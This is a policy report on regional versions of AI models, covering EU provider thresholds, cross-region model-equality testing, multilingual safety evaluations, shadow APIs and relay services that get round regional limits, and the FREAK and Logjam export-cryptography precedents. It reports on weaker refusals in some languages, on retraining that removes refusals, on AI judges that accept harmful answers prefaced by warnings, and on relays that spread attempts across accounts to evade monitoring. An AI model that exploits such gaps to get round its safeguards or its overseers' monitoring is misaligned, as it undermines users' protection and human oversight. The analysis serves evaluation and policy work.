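If a local firm retrains another company's model, the EU has to decide which company is responsible for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the law but are not binding. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm takes on the legal duties of a model's provider only if its changes use more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

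Very few adaptations come close to the threshold. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A firm in Riga that used 10²² operations to retrain the model in Latvian would use a thousandth of the threshold amount. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk or a third of 10²³ for another general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields.

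The threshold doesn't apply when the original developer does the retraining. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission treats any later development by the original provider as part of the same model's life. The company behind the Latvian version could therefore retrain it to any extent without legally creating a new model. The company would still have to update its assessment if the model's behaviour changed materially, so the old test results may not apply even though the model is legally the same.

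Keeping a model out of the EU can also shift responsibility for it. Orrick notes that if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company may count as the provider. It would then be responsible for a model it didn't train and may know little about.

The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to changes in safety, because a small amount of retraining can remove a model's refusals. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, proposes judging modified models by their behaviour. Evaluators could compare what the original and modified models can do, or compare their answers question by question. Regulators could also use indicators that are easier to measure, such as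 the amount of training data, after checking that these predict changes in behaviour.

For regional versions, the question-by-question comparison is more useful, since it can show that two versions with the same total score fail on different questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues didn't set a threshold for how much change makes a model new, which they considered a legal and policy decision. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given amount of retraining could change a model's behaviour. Without such a calculation, a regulator can't safely approve future regional versions based on one test.

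### Companies' own rules on retesting

Signatories of the Code must also write a safety framework that describes when they will run lighter tests between full assessments. The Code's suggested triggers for these tests include time, training compute, stage of development and user access. It doesn't mention a new language or country, but a company could add either, and that would probably be the most useful trigger for regional versions.

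Companies had such frameworks before the Code took effect, and they revise them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, all dated between April and September 2025. A regional version released a year after the main model may therefore be tested under a different edition of the company's framework. The company could truthfully report that both versions had passed its framework, even though the tests were different.

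### How outsiders can check which model they get

People outside a company usually can't inspect a model's weights, but they can compare its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this and uses it to compare answers from companies that host the same open-weight model. A researcher could use the same method to compare the answers a model gives in two countries.

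Suppose she wants to know whether users in Riga and Toronto get the same model. She chooses 25 prompts, sends each one ten times from each city, and saves the 500 answers. She then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by lining them up and counting the positions where the characters match. The distance between the two cities is

distance = similarity within Riga + similarity within Toronto − 2 × similarity between the cities

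If both cities get the same model, an answer from Riga should resemble an answer from Toronto about as much as it resembles another answer from Riga, and the distance will be close to zero. If the average similarities are 0.30 within Riga, 0.32 within Toronto and 0.25 between the cities, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12.

To see whether chance could explain a distance of 0.12, she shuffles the city labels 1,000 times and recalculates the distance each time. If only four shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, *p* is about 0.004, and the two cities are very probably getting different answers.

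Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions about 77% of the time. It detected light retraining more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Retraining on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia passages, so prompts on unrelated subjects may still reveal a change made for one jurisdiction.

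The test always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected a swap between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are closely related, only 76% of the time. An older snapshot of a model is also closely related to the current one, so a researcher would need more samples to be confident of detecting that a region was using it.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test was strict enough that chance alone should have produced fewer than one such result on average. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of the smaller Llama 3 model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

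Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. The researchers didn't tell any of the companies about the work before publishing it. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so anyone who doubts the results can afford to run a similar one.

The results show that models offered under the same name can behave differently, and only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. They don't show that the 11 services were less safe, because a host might compress a model to save money without weakening its refusals much. The results are also now out of date for these particular services.

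Later methods often need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a reference model on the researcher's own computer. The test checks where the service's words rank among the words the reference model was likely to produce. This works for an open-weight model. With a closed model such as ChatGPT, a researcher has no copy of the weights to use as a reference, so she would have to compare one region with another, as in the Riga example.

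Answers can differ between two regions for harmless reasons. The system prompt may mention the user's country, or the company may be halfway through releasing an update. Sampling both regions at the same time with the same settings rules out some of these causes. But many consumer apps don't let users control how random the answers are, so the test works best through an API.

A result of "no difference" is even harder to interpret. A test that uses passages from Wikipedia will miss a filter that blocks only questions about a banned political party. It also can't detect differences in how long a company keeps records or whether anyone reviews them. Two models can also differ in ways that counting matching characters doesn't capture. An outsider testing for safety therefore needs to include sensitive requests, although a company may suspend her account for sending them.

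### What tests in English show about other languages

The joint test that included Cantonese involved institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, though they used only part of it for some languages. An AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

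Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. The gap with English was larger for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model did about 8 percentage points worse in English than in the best language, and the other did about 14 points worse. So a company can't estimate its result for Latvian by subtracting a few points from its English result. The two models also differed by up to 31 points in Swahili on the same kind of harm, so a correction worked out for one model might be badly wrong for another.

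The AI judge was another source of error. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. These disagreement rates are as large as the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure. The most common problem involved answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers. Vij and colleagues used the human verdicts for their main results, but a company that relied on an AI judge could easily miss a weak regional version.

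Some tests also become invalid in another country. One prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy it there was no longer a failure.

Poor language skills can make a model look safe, just as some small models resisted jailbreaks because they couldn't follow the prompts. When testers asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's biological parent, the model produced a muddled passage about a film star. If the next version speaks better Telugu, it might answer the question, so the earlier result would no longer be reassuring.

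The institutes presented their findings as indicative. They based the results on a single run per language, had few reviewers for most languages, and sometimes worked with awkward translations. They also tested the same models in different languages rather than separate regional versions.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that found a clearer gap. Llama 3.1 received the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe.

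By the same statistics as in the Latvian example, English's zero failures in 75 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.9%. Tagalog had five unsafe answers (*p* of about 0.06 compared with English), so that difference alone could be chance. Swahili and Bengali had eight each (*p* of about 0.008), which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. However, a small AI model judged all the answers, and if it made more mistakes outside English, the real gap could be larger or smaller.

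Who controls a test also affects who can repeat it. In the joint exercise, Singapore chose the models, ran the main tests and built the tools, while Kenya's team reviewed the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls this an "extractive collaboration" because Kenya had no documented say over the models or measures and no documented right to repeat the evaluation. If a developer later changed the version Kenyans use, Kenya's reviewers would have the expertise to spot new problems in Swahili but might be unable to rerun the test.

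### Reusing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two, and proposes templates that developers can reuse for different systems.

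For a regional version, a company can often keep the structure of the case and replace some of the evidence. How much it must replace depends on the argument:

- The model lacks the ability to do something dangerous. This will probably still hold after modest retraining in a new language, unless the company also adds new tools or technical knowledge.
- The model has the ability but refuses to use it. This is much more fragile, because retraining can weaken refusals and a classifier may not understand the language.
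- The regional version is no worse than the original. This requires a direct comparison, and it is only as good as the evidence that the original was safe.

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a stable design. An aircraft's control system, for example, stays as its engineers certified it until someone deliberately changes it. But an organisation that builds on another company's AI model may get an update without notice, after which its safety case no longer describes the system it uses.

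One proposed solution is to treat the safety case as a versioned document that tools update as new test results come in. A registry would store the approved cases so that regulators and auditors could trace changes. If the registry recorded the exact model snapshot, safeguards and languages that each case covered, a regulator could quickly see whether anyone had tested the version used in its country.

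One can reasonably object that requiring a new case for every regional version would take too much time and expert labor. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. At 20 days each, a company that tested six regional versions one after another would need 120 business days, about half a year. By then it might have replaced the model, and users would have waited for improvements, including safety fixes. Expert testers are also scarce, and they may do more good looking for new dangers in the main model than repeating the same biology questions on six similar versions.

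The most sensible compromise is to repeat the tests whose results the change could have affected. For the Latvian version, these would cover refusals, the classifier in Latvian, and misuse of the public registers. The company could reuse most of its evidence on biological weapons after a short check that the model's abilities hadn't changed. If the check showed that they had, the company would have to run the full tests.

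### One document for a whole family

Companies often release several sizes of a model together and want to assess them together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, the Code's exemption for similarly safe models means it has to do very little extra work on those two.

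Applying the most capable model's test results to other versions makes sense when the main danger is what that model can do. It makes less sense for refusals, because a smaller model may be easier to trick even if it knows less. It also works less well for regional versions, which may have the same abilities as the main model but different safeguards.

Summaries of training data show how a single report on a family of models can hide differences between them. The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train each model. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found that Google had used single documents for broad families of models, even where the models and their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these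 often revealed important differences.

The lab also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not have needed a second summary if Sol was built on Luna, but the lab couldn't tell whether Sol was. A Latvian regulator who received one safety report for "the GPT-5.6 family" could also have difficulty telling how the versions were related. Before relying on the report, she would need to ask which snapshots the company had tested, with which safeguards and in which languages.

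## How a weak version in one region affects people elsewhere

A Latvian regulator can ask a company how it tested the version of an AI model that Latvians use. She has much less influence over the versions in other countries, although a weak one could hurt Latvians too. The fullest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s, American export rules led companies to ship weaker encryption abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that software still supported it, which put people at risk everywhere, including in the United States.

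### Encryption made for export

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers first agree on a secret key so that eavesdroppers see only scrambled data. The standard for doing this is TLS, whose early versions were called SSL. With RSA, one of the main methods, an eavesdropper can recover the key by splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, which gets harder as the number gets longer.

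The US government allowed companies to export only products with short keys. For RSA, the limit was 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), only the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, was supposed to be able to break keys of this size.

American websites had to serve both Americans, whose browsers supported strong encryption, and foreigners, whose browsers supported only weak encryption. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included both strong modes and deliberately weak "export" modes. The browser sends a list of the modes it accepts, and the server picks one. If both support a strong mode, they should use it, so the weak modes should have affected only people with export browsers.

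Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. The US relaxed its rules in 2000, the export modes were declared obsolete in the next version of TLS, and the main browsers stopped offering them. But *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the code for the weak modes stayed in the software libraries that browsers rely on, and that some servers kept accepting them.

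### FREAK and Logjam

Beurdouche and colleagues found a way to make modern browsers fall back to the weak RSA mode, an attack known as FREAK. The attacker has to control part of the network between the browser and the website, as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi does. When the browser requests ordinary RSA, the attacker changes the request to export RSA, and the website returns a 512-bit key with its genuine signature. Browsers should reject a key of a type they didn't request, but because of a bug, many accepted it and used it in place of the strong one. An attacker who has factored the short key can then pose as the website and read or change everything sent between it and the browser.

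Factoring a key took a few hours on rented computers. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to factor the key on the NSA's website. This let them insert content into the site but did not give them access to the agency's network.

Experts had known about the leftover modes but wrongly thought them mostly harmless. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains what they missed. Two modern programs were supposed to choose a strong mode, but the browsers had a bug. More than a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported export RSA, when experts believed hardly any did. Factoring a new key for every connection had seemed like too much work, but many servers reused the same short key for days.

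Logjam, which Adrian and colleagues published the same year, affected Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a key. The fault was in the TLS standard itself, so a browser that followed it correctly could still be vulnerable. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the mode it had chosen, so an attacker could request the export mode, relabel the reply as the ordinary mode, and pass it to the browser with a valid signature.

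Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number, and most of the work of breaking it depends only on that prime. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week of computing on each of two common 512-bit primes, and could then break a single connection in a median of 70 seconds. By 2017, newer software and hardware could do the same week-long computation in about two days.

| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
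| Weak component | 512-bit RSA key | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman prime |
| Where the fault was | Software in many browsers | The TLS standard |
| Work needed to break it | A few hours and about $100 per key | About a week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
| Servers still supporting the weak mode | More than 25% of HTTPS servers | 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular |

The victims could be Americans using up-to-date browsers on American websites. They were at risk because up-to-date systems could still use the old export mode, and an attacker could force them into it. An old export browser in Lyon, by contrast, put only its owner's connections at risk. Removing the mode from either the browser or the website would have prevented the attack. After Logjam, the major browsers began refusing short keys, which protected their users even on websites that had not changed.

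The weak mode also became easier to break as computers and methods improved, so encryption meant for a spy agency to break could eventually be broken for $100. Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* concludes that the export rules weakened the protocol's design until it directly harmed people using modern cryptography.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

A weak model in one region doesn't usually weaken the models used elsewhere. If a bank in Dubai stays on GPT-5.6, a student in Toronto still uses GPT-6, and a stranger on her Wi-Fi can't make her app switch to GPT-5.6.

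Users of Fable 5 could trigger its fallback to Opus 4.8 by what they wrote. A company could accidentally create a similar path between versions if it sent a busy region's overflow traffic to another region that had an older snapshot or lacked a classifier. It would then need to test the versions its users could end up on as well as the ones they normally get.

Without such a path, a weak version can still affect people elsewhere if they use it themselves or if its output reaches them.

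### How people get around regional limits

People have got around regional limits on AI from the start. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) used a classifier to detect ChatGPT's writing habits, such as frequent use of the word "delve", in scientific preprints. They estimated that ChatGPT had been used in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI prohibited access. The gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot opened to the general public, so a Chinese substitute can't explain it.

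Most of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, where many scientists want help with their English, so higher use in restricted countries doesn't mean that the ban encouraged people. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and still found more use in the restricted ones. Their results are about scientists and GPT-3.5, and OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024.

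By 2026, businesses were selling ways around regional restrictions on AI services. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) describes research by the security company Team Cymru into "transfer stations", relay servers whose operators pool many AI accounts and sell access to them. The AI company sees only the relay, not the customer or the customer's country. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The relays ran on 457 networks, so no single hosting company could shut down most of them.

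Several people can use the same relay, so the number of relays doesn't show how many people use them. In one cluster that Team Cymru examined, a little over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. Seventeen relays sent 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru, which couldn't see what anyone had asked, suggests this could be large-scale automated querying, but coding assistants also send far more text than they receive.

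ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found relay services selling access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 such services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspected of Chinese links rose in the days after new American models came out, though Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, acknowledges that its data can't confirm the cause. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that larger Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had instead reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

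All these people wanted models that companies were withholding from them. None of the evidence shows an attacker choosing a country because its version had weaker safeguards. But the methods that let someone get a better model by appearing to be in Singapore would often also work for getting a less protected one offered in another country.

How easily people outside a region can reach its weak version depends on how the company restricts access. A check on network addresses is easy to get around. Existing AWS customers may not need to get around any check, because they choose the region their model runs in. The Emirati version of ChatGPT is much harder to reach, because it is open only to eligible organisations.

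Relays can also weaken safeguards that depend on monitoring. If a relay spreads one person's repeated attempts over several accounts and mixes them with other customers' requests, the company may not notice the pattern. The company can ban an account, but the relay's owner can replace it, and the ban may cut off customers who did nothing dangerous.

### Unofficial versions

People who get around a regional limit don't always get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models in places where the developer doesn't offer them, without documenting where their answers come from. They identified 17 such services and tested three popular ones in detail by sending the same questions to each and to the developer's official service.

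The tests covered 24 endpoints, each offering a named model through a particular service. Eleven failed a test meant to identify a model from its answers, and another three gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, compared with about 37% for the model that the shadow services sold under that name.

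Some answers were slightly less harmful than the official model's, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues point out that identifying a model from its answers is probabilistic, and that an unstable service could behave oddly without having swapped the model. Still, the results suggest that a ban can produce an unofficial regional version that its supposed developer has never tested and can't fix. Individuals ran 15 of the 17 services without giving verifiable details about themselves, and four of the services have since closed.

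The false labels can mislead people in other countries too. Zhang and colleagues found these services in the code of 187 research papers, more than 60% of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. If researchers studying jailbreaks tested a cheap substitute that they believed was GPT-5, a regulator in Ottawa who relied on their results would be wrong about the model that Canadians use.

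### When only the output crosses the border

A weak version could harm people in other countries even if the company blocked every foreigner from using it. In the invented example of the shared photo account, someone could use country B's weaker version to write a phishing message to an ex-partner in country A, and the better safeguards in A would not stop it. The Dutch ruling on Grok raised the same problem with photos.

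The harm can also be accidental. A programmer in one country may use an old model to write the login page for a clinic in another. Patients who have never used the model then depend on how securely it writes code. AI agents that exchange messages can spread harm more directly. If an attacker hijacks a poorly protected assistant at a supplier in Casablanca, it can send malicious instructions to a customer's assistant in Lyon from an address the customer trusts.

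Output can also become training data through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites an April 2026 White House memorandum which found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

A developer who distils a weakly protected regional version may copy its flaws along with its abilities, and the original company cannot then patch the copy. CrowdStrike's results for the Llama model trained on R1's answers make this plausible.

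### Why the weakest version matters most

An attacker who can choose between versions will care mainly about the weakest. Suppose he can try one attack on each of three versions, with chances of success of 1%, 1% and 20%. If the results are independent, his chance of at least one success is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80), or about 21.6%. With only the two strong versions available, it would be about 2%.

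| What the company does | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| Halves the success rate on both strong versions | 20.8% |
| Halves the success rate on the weak version | 11.8% |
| Makes the weak version as strong as the others | 3.0% |
| Keeps three in four attackers away from the weak version | 6.9% on average |

Improving the strong versions barely helps here, even if they have 98% of the users. Restricting access to the weak version can help more than halving its failure rate would, provided the restriction works.

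The attempts wouldn't be independent, but this hardly changes the chance that at least one succeeds. That chance is 20% if every attack that beats a strong version also beats the weak one and 22% if no attack beats more than one version, so the true figure must be between the two.

The assumption of independence fails in a more important way when the attacker learns from each attempt. He can practise on the weak version, learn which wording works, and use the improved attack on a strong version, where his chance of success may no longer be 1%. Few finished prompts that worked on one generation of Gemma also worked on another, but regional versions that share a snapshot are much more alike than those generations are. The company can also learn from his attempts. If it links its records across regions, two failed attempts in one country could get him blocked before he makes a third.

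The calculation also treats every success as equally useful to him. An old snapshot may be easy to jailbreak but provide little information he couldn't find elsewhere. He may also have better options than any regional version, such as another company's current model with weak safeguards, or an open-weight model he has retrained to stop refusing.

A weak regional version adds most to the danger elsewhere when it is more capable than any other model that is equally easy to misuse. The greatest concern is probably a version with a company's newest weights and fewer safeguards. An old model that often fails to refuse harmful requests is less dangerous to people elsewhere, though it may be a serious danger to those who use it every day.

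### The case against a single version

A flaw in a single worldwide version affects everyone at once, which is the main objection to having a company give everybody its best version and retire the rest.

Computer security researchers debated this two decades ago. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's Windows had created a monoculture, like a region where every farmer plants the same crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the US in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly between computers because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

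Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A hospital with a spare computer can cope when the first one breaks down by chance, but if both run the same software, an attack that stops one will stop the other. Only a different kind of computer helps against that. The group that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, which is reason for some caution, although it said the authors' conclusions were independent of its own.

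Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after the report appeared. He repeated the argument in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), noting that monocultures in farming need ever more energy and fertiliser. The paper was his side of a published debate with Dave Aucsmith, part of a wider dispute over whether software monocultures existed.

Deploying several versions of a model can raise the chance that at least one has a serious flaw while lowering the chance that all of them do. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A company with four fully independent versions has a 34% chance that at least one is flawed (1 − 0.9⁴), but only a 0.01% chance that all four are (0.1⁴). With a single version, both chances are 10%.

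Using four versions makes failures smaller but more frequent, and doesn't reduce the average number of people exposed. If the company has 400 million users, a single version that exposes all of them 10% of the time exposes 40 million on average. Four versions with 100 million users each, and the same 10% rate, also expose 40 million on average.

Whether several regional versions are safer than one shared version depends on the harm. Suppose each version independently has a 10% chance of being flawed. An attacker who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one flawed version, and having four versions instead of one raises the chance that he can find one from 10% to 34%. But four versions make it a thousand times less likely that one malicious instruction, hidden in a common document, hijacks the assistants in every hospital on the same day. Hospitals in unaffected regions could keep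 working and perhaps take some patients from the affected ones.

### Why regional versions are not independent

The 0.01% figure is unrealistic for versions from one company. They usually share a main training run, most of their post-training and often a classifier, and the same staff test them. A flaw in any of these can appear in every version.

Suppose the parts the versions share have an 8% chance of containing a serious flaw. If those parts are sound, each version has about a 2.2% chance of a flaw of its own. Each version's total risk is still 10%.

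| | At least one version is flawed | Every version is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One worldwide version | 10% | 10% |
| Four independent versions | 34% | 0.01% |
| Four versions with shared parts | 16% | 8% |

The company in the last row has reduced the risk that all its versions fail together by only a fifth. It has also increased the chance that at least one fails, and it now has four versions to fix.

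Encryption software has had shared flaws of this kind. BoringSSL and LibreSSL began as copies of OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library on servers, and other teams then developed them separately. Beurdouche and colleagues found that earlier versions of both had inherited the FREAK flaw. Separate development helped somewhat, because both teams had fixed the flaw before the attack became known.

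Apple's, Microsoft's and IBM's own TLS libraries were also vulnerable to FREAK. Beurdouche and colleagues think programmers introduced such flaws by combining the TLS standard's many modes in the same careless way. Models from different companies also share some failures. For example, the newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all wrote insecure text searches.

None of this evidence measures how often the same attack works on several regional versions of one model. Even if few prompts that break one version also break another, a determined attacker could probably search for a new prompt for each version. If two regional versions differ only in their filters, any attack that gets past both filters reaches the same weights.

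Logjam qualifies the monoculture argument. About 92% of the popular sites that supported the weak mode used one of two primes, so an attacker could do two weeks of computing and then attack tens of thousands of sites. If every site had used its own prime, the attacker would have needed another week for each. A universal jailbreak saves work in the same way, since experts may spend hours finding one and then use it wherever the model runs.

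Adrian and colleagues see no disadvantage in sharing a prime that is strong enough. They worried about sharing a 1024-bit prime because they thought a government could break it. They estimated that special hardware costing roughly $13 million could complete the initial computation for one such prime in a year, allowing its owner to eavesdrop on about two-thirds of the virtual private networks of the type they scanned. By the same reasoning, one very well-defended model could be safer than four mediocre ones, but nobody can yet make a model as reliable as a strong prime.

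A company can also get some of the benefit of diversity without regional versions. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble parts of Windows Vista's code to make it more resilient to viruses and worms. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that this gave Geer a sense of "total vindication". An AI company could run several different classifiers around one model, so that an attack that gets past one may be caught by another. Every user would still get the same fixes on the same day.

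Customers can diversify as well. A hospital that wants a backup for its AI assistant would gain little from another regional version of the same model. A model from a different company would protect it better, though not completely, and the hospital would have to test both models.

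## What regional versions of apps and operating systems have shown

Regional versions of phone apps are much easier to study than regional versions of AI models. A researcher can download the copy of an app that Google's Play store offers in each country, take the files apart and see where they differ. Three research groups have done this with thousands of Android apps. They found many differences, some of which left people in one country less protected than people in another. But they had trouble telling whether a country had its own version of an app or just hadn't received the latest update yet.

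### Three measurements of Android apps

Kumar, Virkud and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps*, tried to download 5,684 popular apps in 26 countries in June 2020. They used a separate Google account for each country and sent each download through a server that Google identified as being in that country. They downloaded 5,385 apps in at least one country, and 596 of those (11.1%) had files that differed between countries.

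The researchers then compared the settings that developers declare in an app's files and found 127 apps that requested different permissions in different countries. Of these, 49 requested permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as access to the camera or location, in only some countries. They also found 118 apps with extra advertising trackers in some countries. There was usually only one extra tracker, but the game Swamp Attack had 15 more in Iran and Kenya than elsewhere.

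Twenty-three apps allowed unencrypted traffic in some countries but not in others. Three of these were VPN apps, which people often install to protect their traffic. Kumar and colleagues read the apps' settings without running the apps, so they don't know whether any sent unencrypted data. They also added 1,219 apps by searching for terms such as "privacy" and "vpn", so security apps make up a larger share of their sample than of the apps on most people's phones.

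Richer countries sometimes got the weaker version. In 16 countries, including the US, Canada and Germany, the Reuters news app used an old type of digital signature, which phones use to check that nobody has tampered with an app. Most other countries got a newer type. One of the VPN apps allowed unencrypted traffic only in the UK, Tunisia and Venezuela.

*Code Speaks Louder* (Guo, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared the code of apps from different countries, because two copies of an app can have the same permissions and still behave differently. In October 2024 the researchers downloaded 21,120 free apps using accounts registered in ten countries. Developers often scramble the names in their code, which makes two copies hard to compare, but they can't scramble the names of Android's own functions. The researchers' software therefore traced each chain of steps in an app until it reached an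 Android function, such as one that reads the phone's location. If a chain appeared in only one country's copy, the software flagged it, and a language model described what the extra code did and how it might affect security.

The software found code differences in 1,902 apps. In 780 of them, the only differences were in code the app never used, which left 1,122 apps (5.3%) with different features. When the researchers checked a sample of 103 apps by hand, about 92% of the software's descriptions were correct, and it had found about 89% of the differences they identified.

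Some companies publish a separate app for each country, and the Play store treats these as unrelated products. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps*, call such apps GeoTwins. Among about 1.1 million apps, they found 81,963 pairs with similar icons and similar internal names that contained different country names or codes.

That number makes the practice look more common than it is, because a large family of related apps produces many pairs. American Express's nine national apps make 36 pairs, and a family of 300 apps would make 44,850. All the pairs came from 859 families, and the median family had only two apps.

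Most twins were very similar. In a sample of 383 pairs, each from a different family, over 80% had identical permissions. But the Japanese version of the game Unison League, unlike the English one, requests the player's precise location. The Slovak version of a book app included a location service that its Czech twin lacked.

Alecci and colleagues also compared copies of the same app from seven cities. The Play store delivers an app as a main file plus smaller files for the user's language and type of phone. Alecci and colleagues argue that the two earlier studies didn't separate these files and may have counted ordinary language packs as regional differences. They therefore compared only the main file, which should be the same everywhere, and found that it differed between cities in 33 of the 382 apps they sampled.

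| | Apps compared | Places | Share that differed | Precaution against updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 5,385 | 26 countries | 11.1% | Downloaded each batch in every country on the same day |
| Guo and colleagues | 21,120 | 10 countries | 5.3% | Downloaded each app in every country at almost the same time |
| Alecci and colleagues | 382 | 7 cities | 8.6% | Downloaded the latest versions in every city at the same time |

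### Deliberate versions and unfinished updates

The Play store lets developers release an update first to a random share of users or to chosen countries. Until the rollout finishes, two people can have different versions of an app that the developer wants to be the same everywhere.

Kumar and colleagues tried to rule out app updates as the cause of the differences they found. They recorded updates every day for a month and found that about 1.1% of apps had one on an average day. At that rate, about 59 of the 5,385 apps would have changed on the day of the download, far fewer than the 596 that differed.

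This comparison accounts for updates that developers published during the downloads, but not for gradual rollouts that had already started. If every update took ten days to reach everyone, about 11% of apps would be partway through a rollout at any time, which is almost exactly the share that differed. Gradual rollouts could easily explain many of the differences, but probably not all of them, because many developers release updates all at once.

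Using one account per country makes the problem worse. Suppose a new version has reached a random 20% of users worldwide. The chance that 26 accounts all still have the old version is 0.8²⁶, or about 0.3%, so the researchers would almost certainly see an apparent difference between countries, even if they downloaded all the copies at the same moment. With ten accounts, as in Guo and colleagues' study, they would still see one about 89% of the time.

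Some of Guo and colleagues' examples look like unfinished updates. To show that they had obtained country-specific copies, they list the files of one app from India and the US. The Indian files are version 277 and the American ones 278, so India may have had the previous release. They also found apps that checked for a valid licence in one country but not in another, and noticed that a newer Google security check had replaced the old one. A developer halfway through switching checks would produce the same result.

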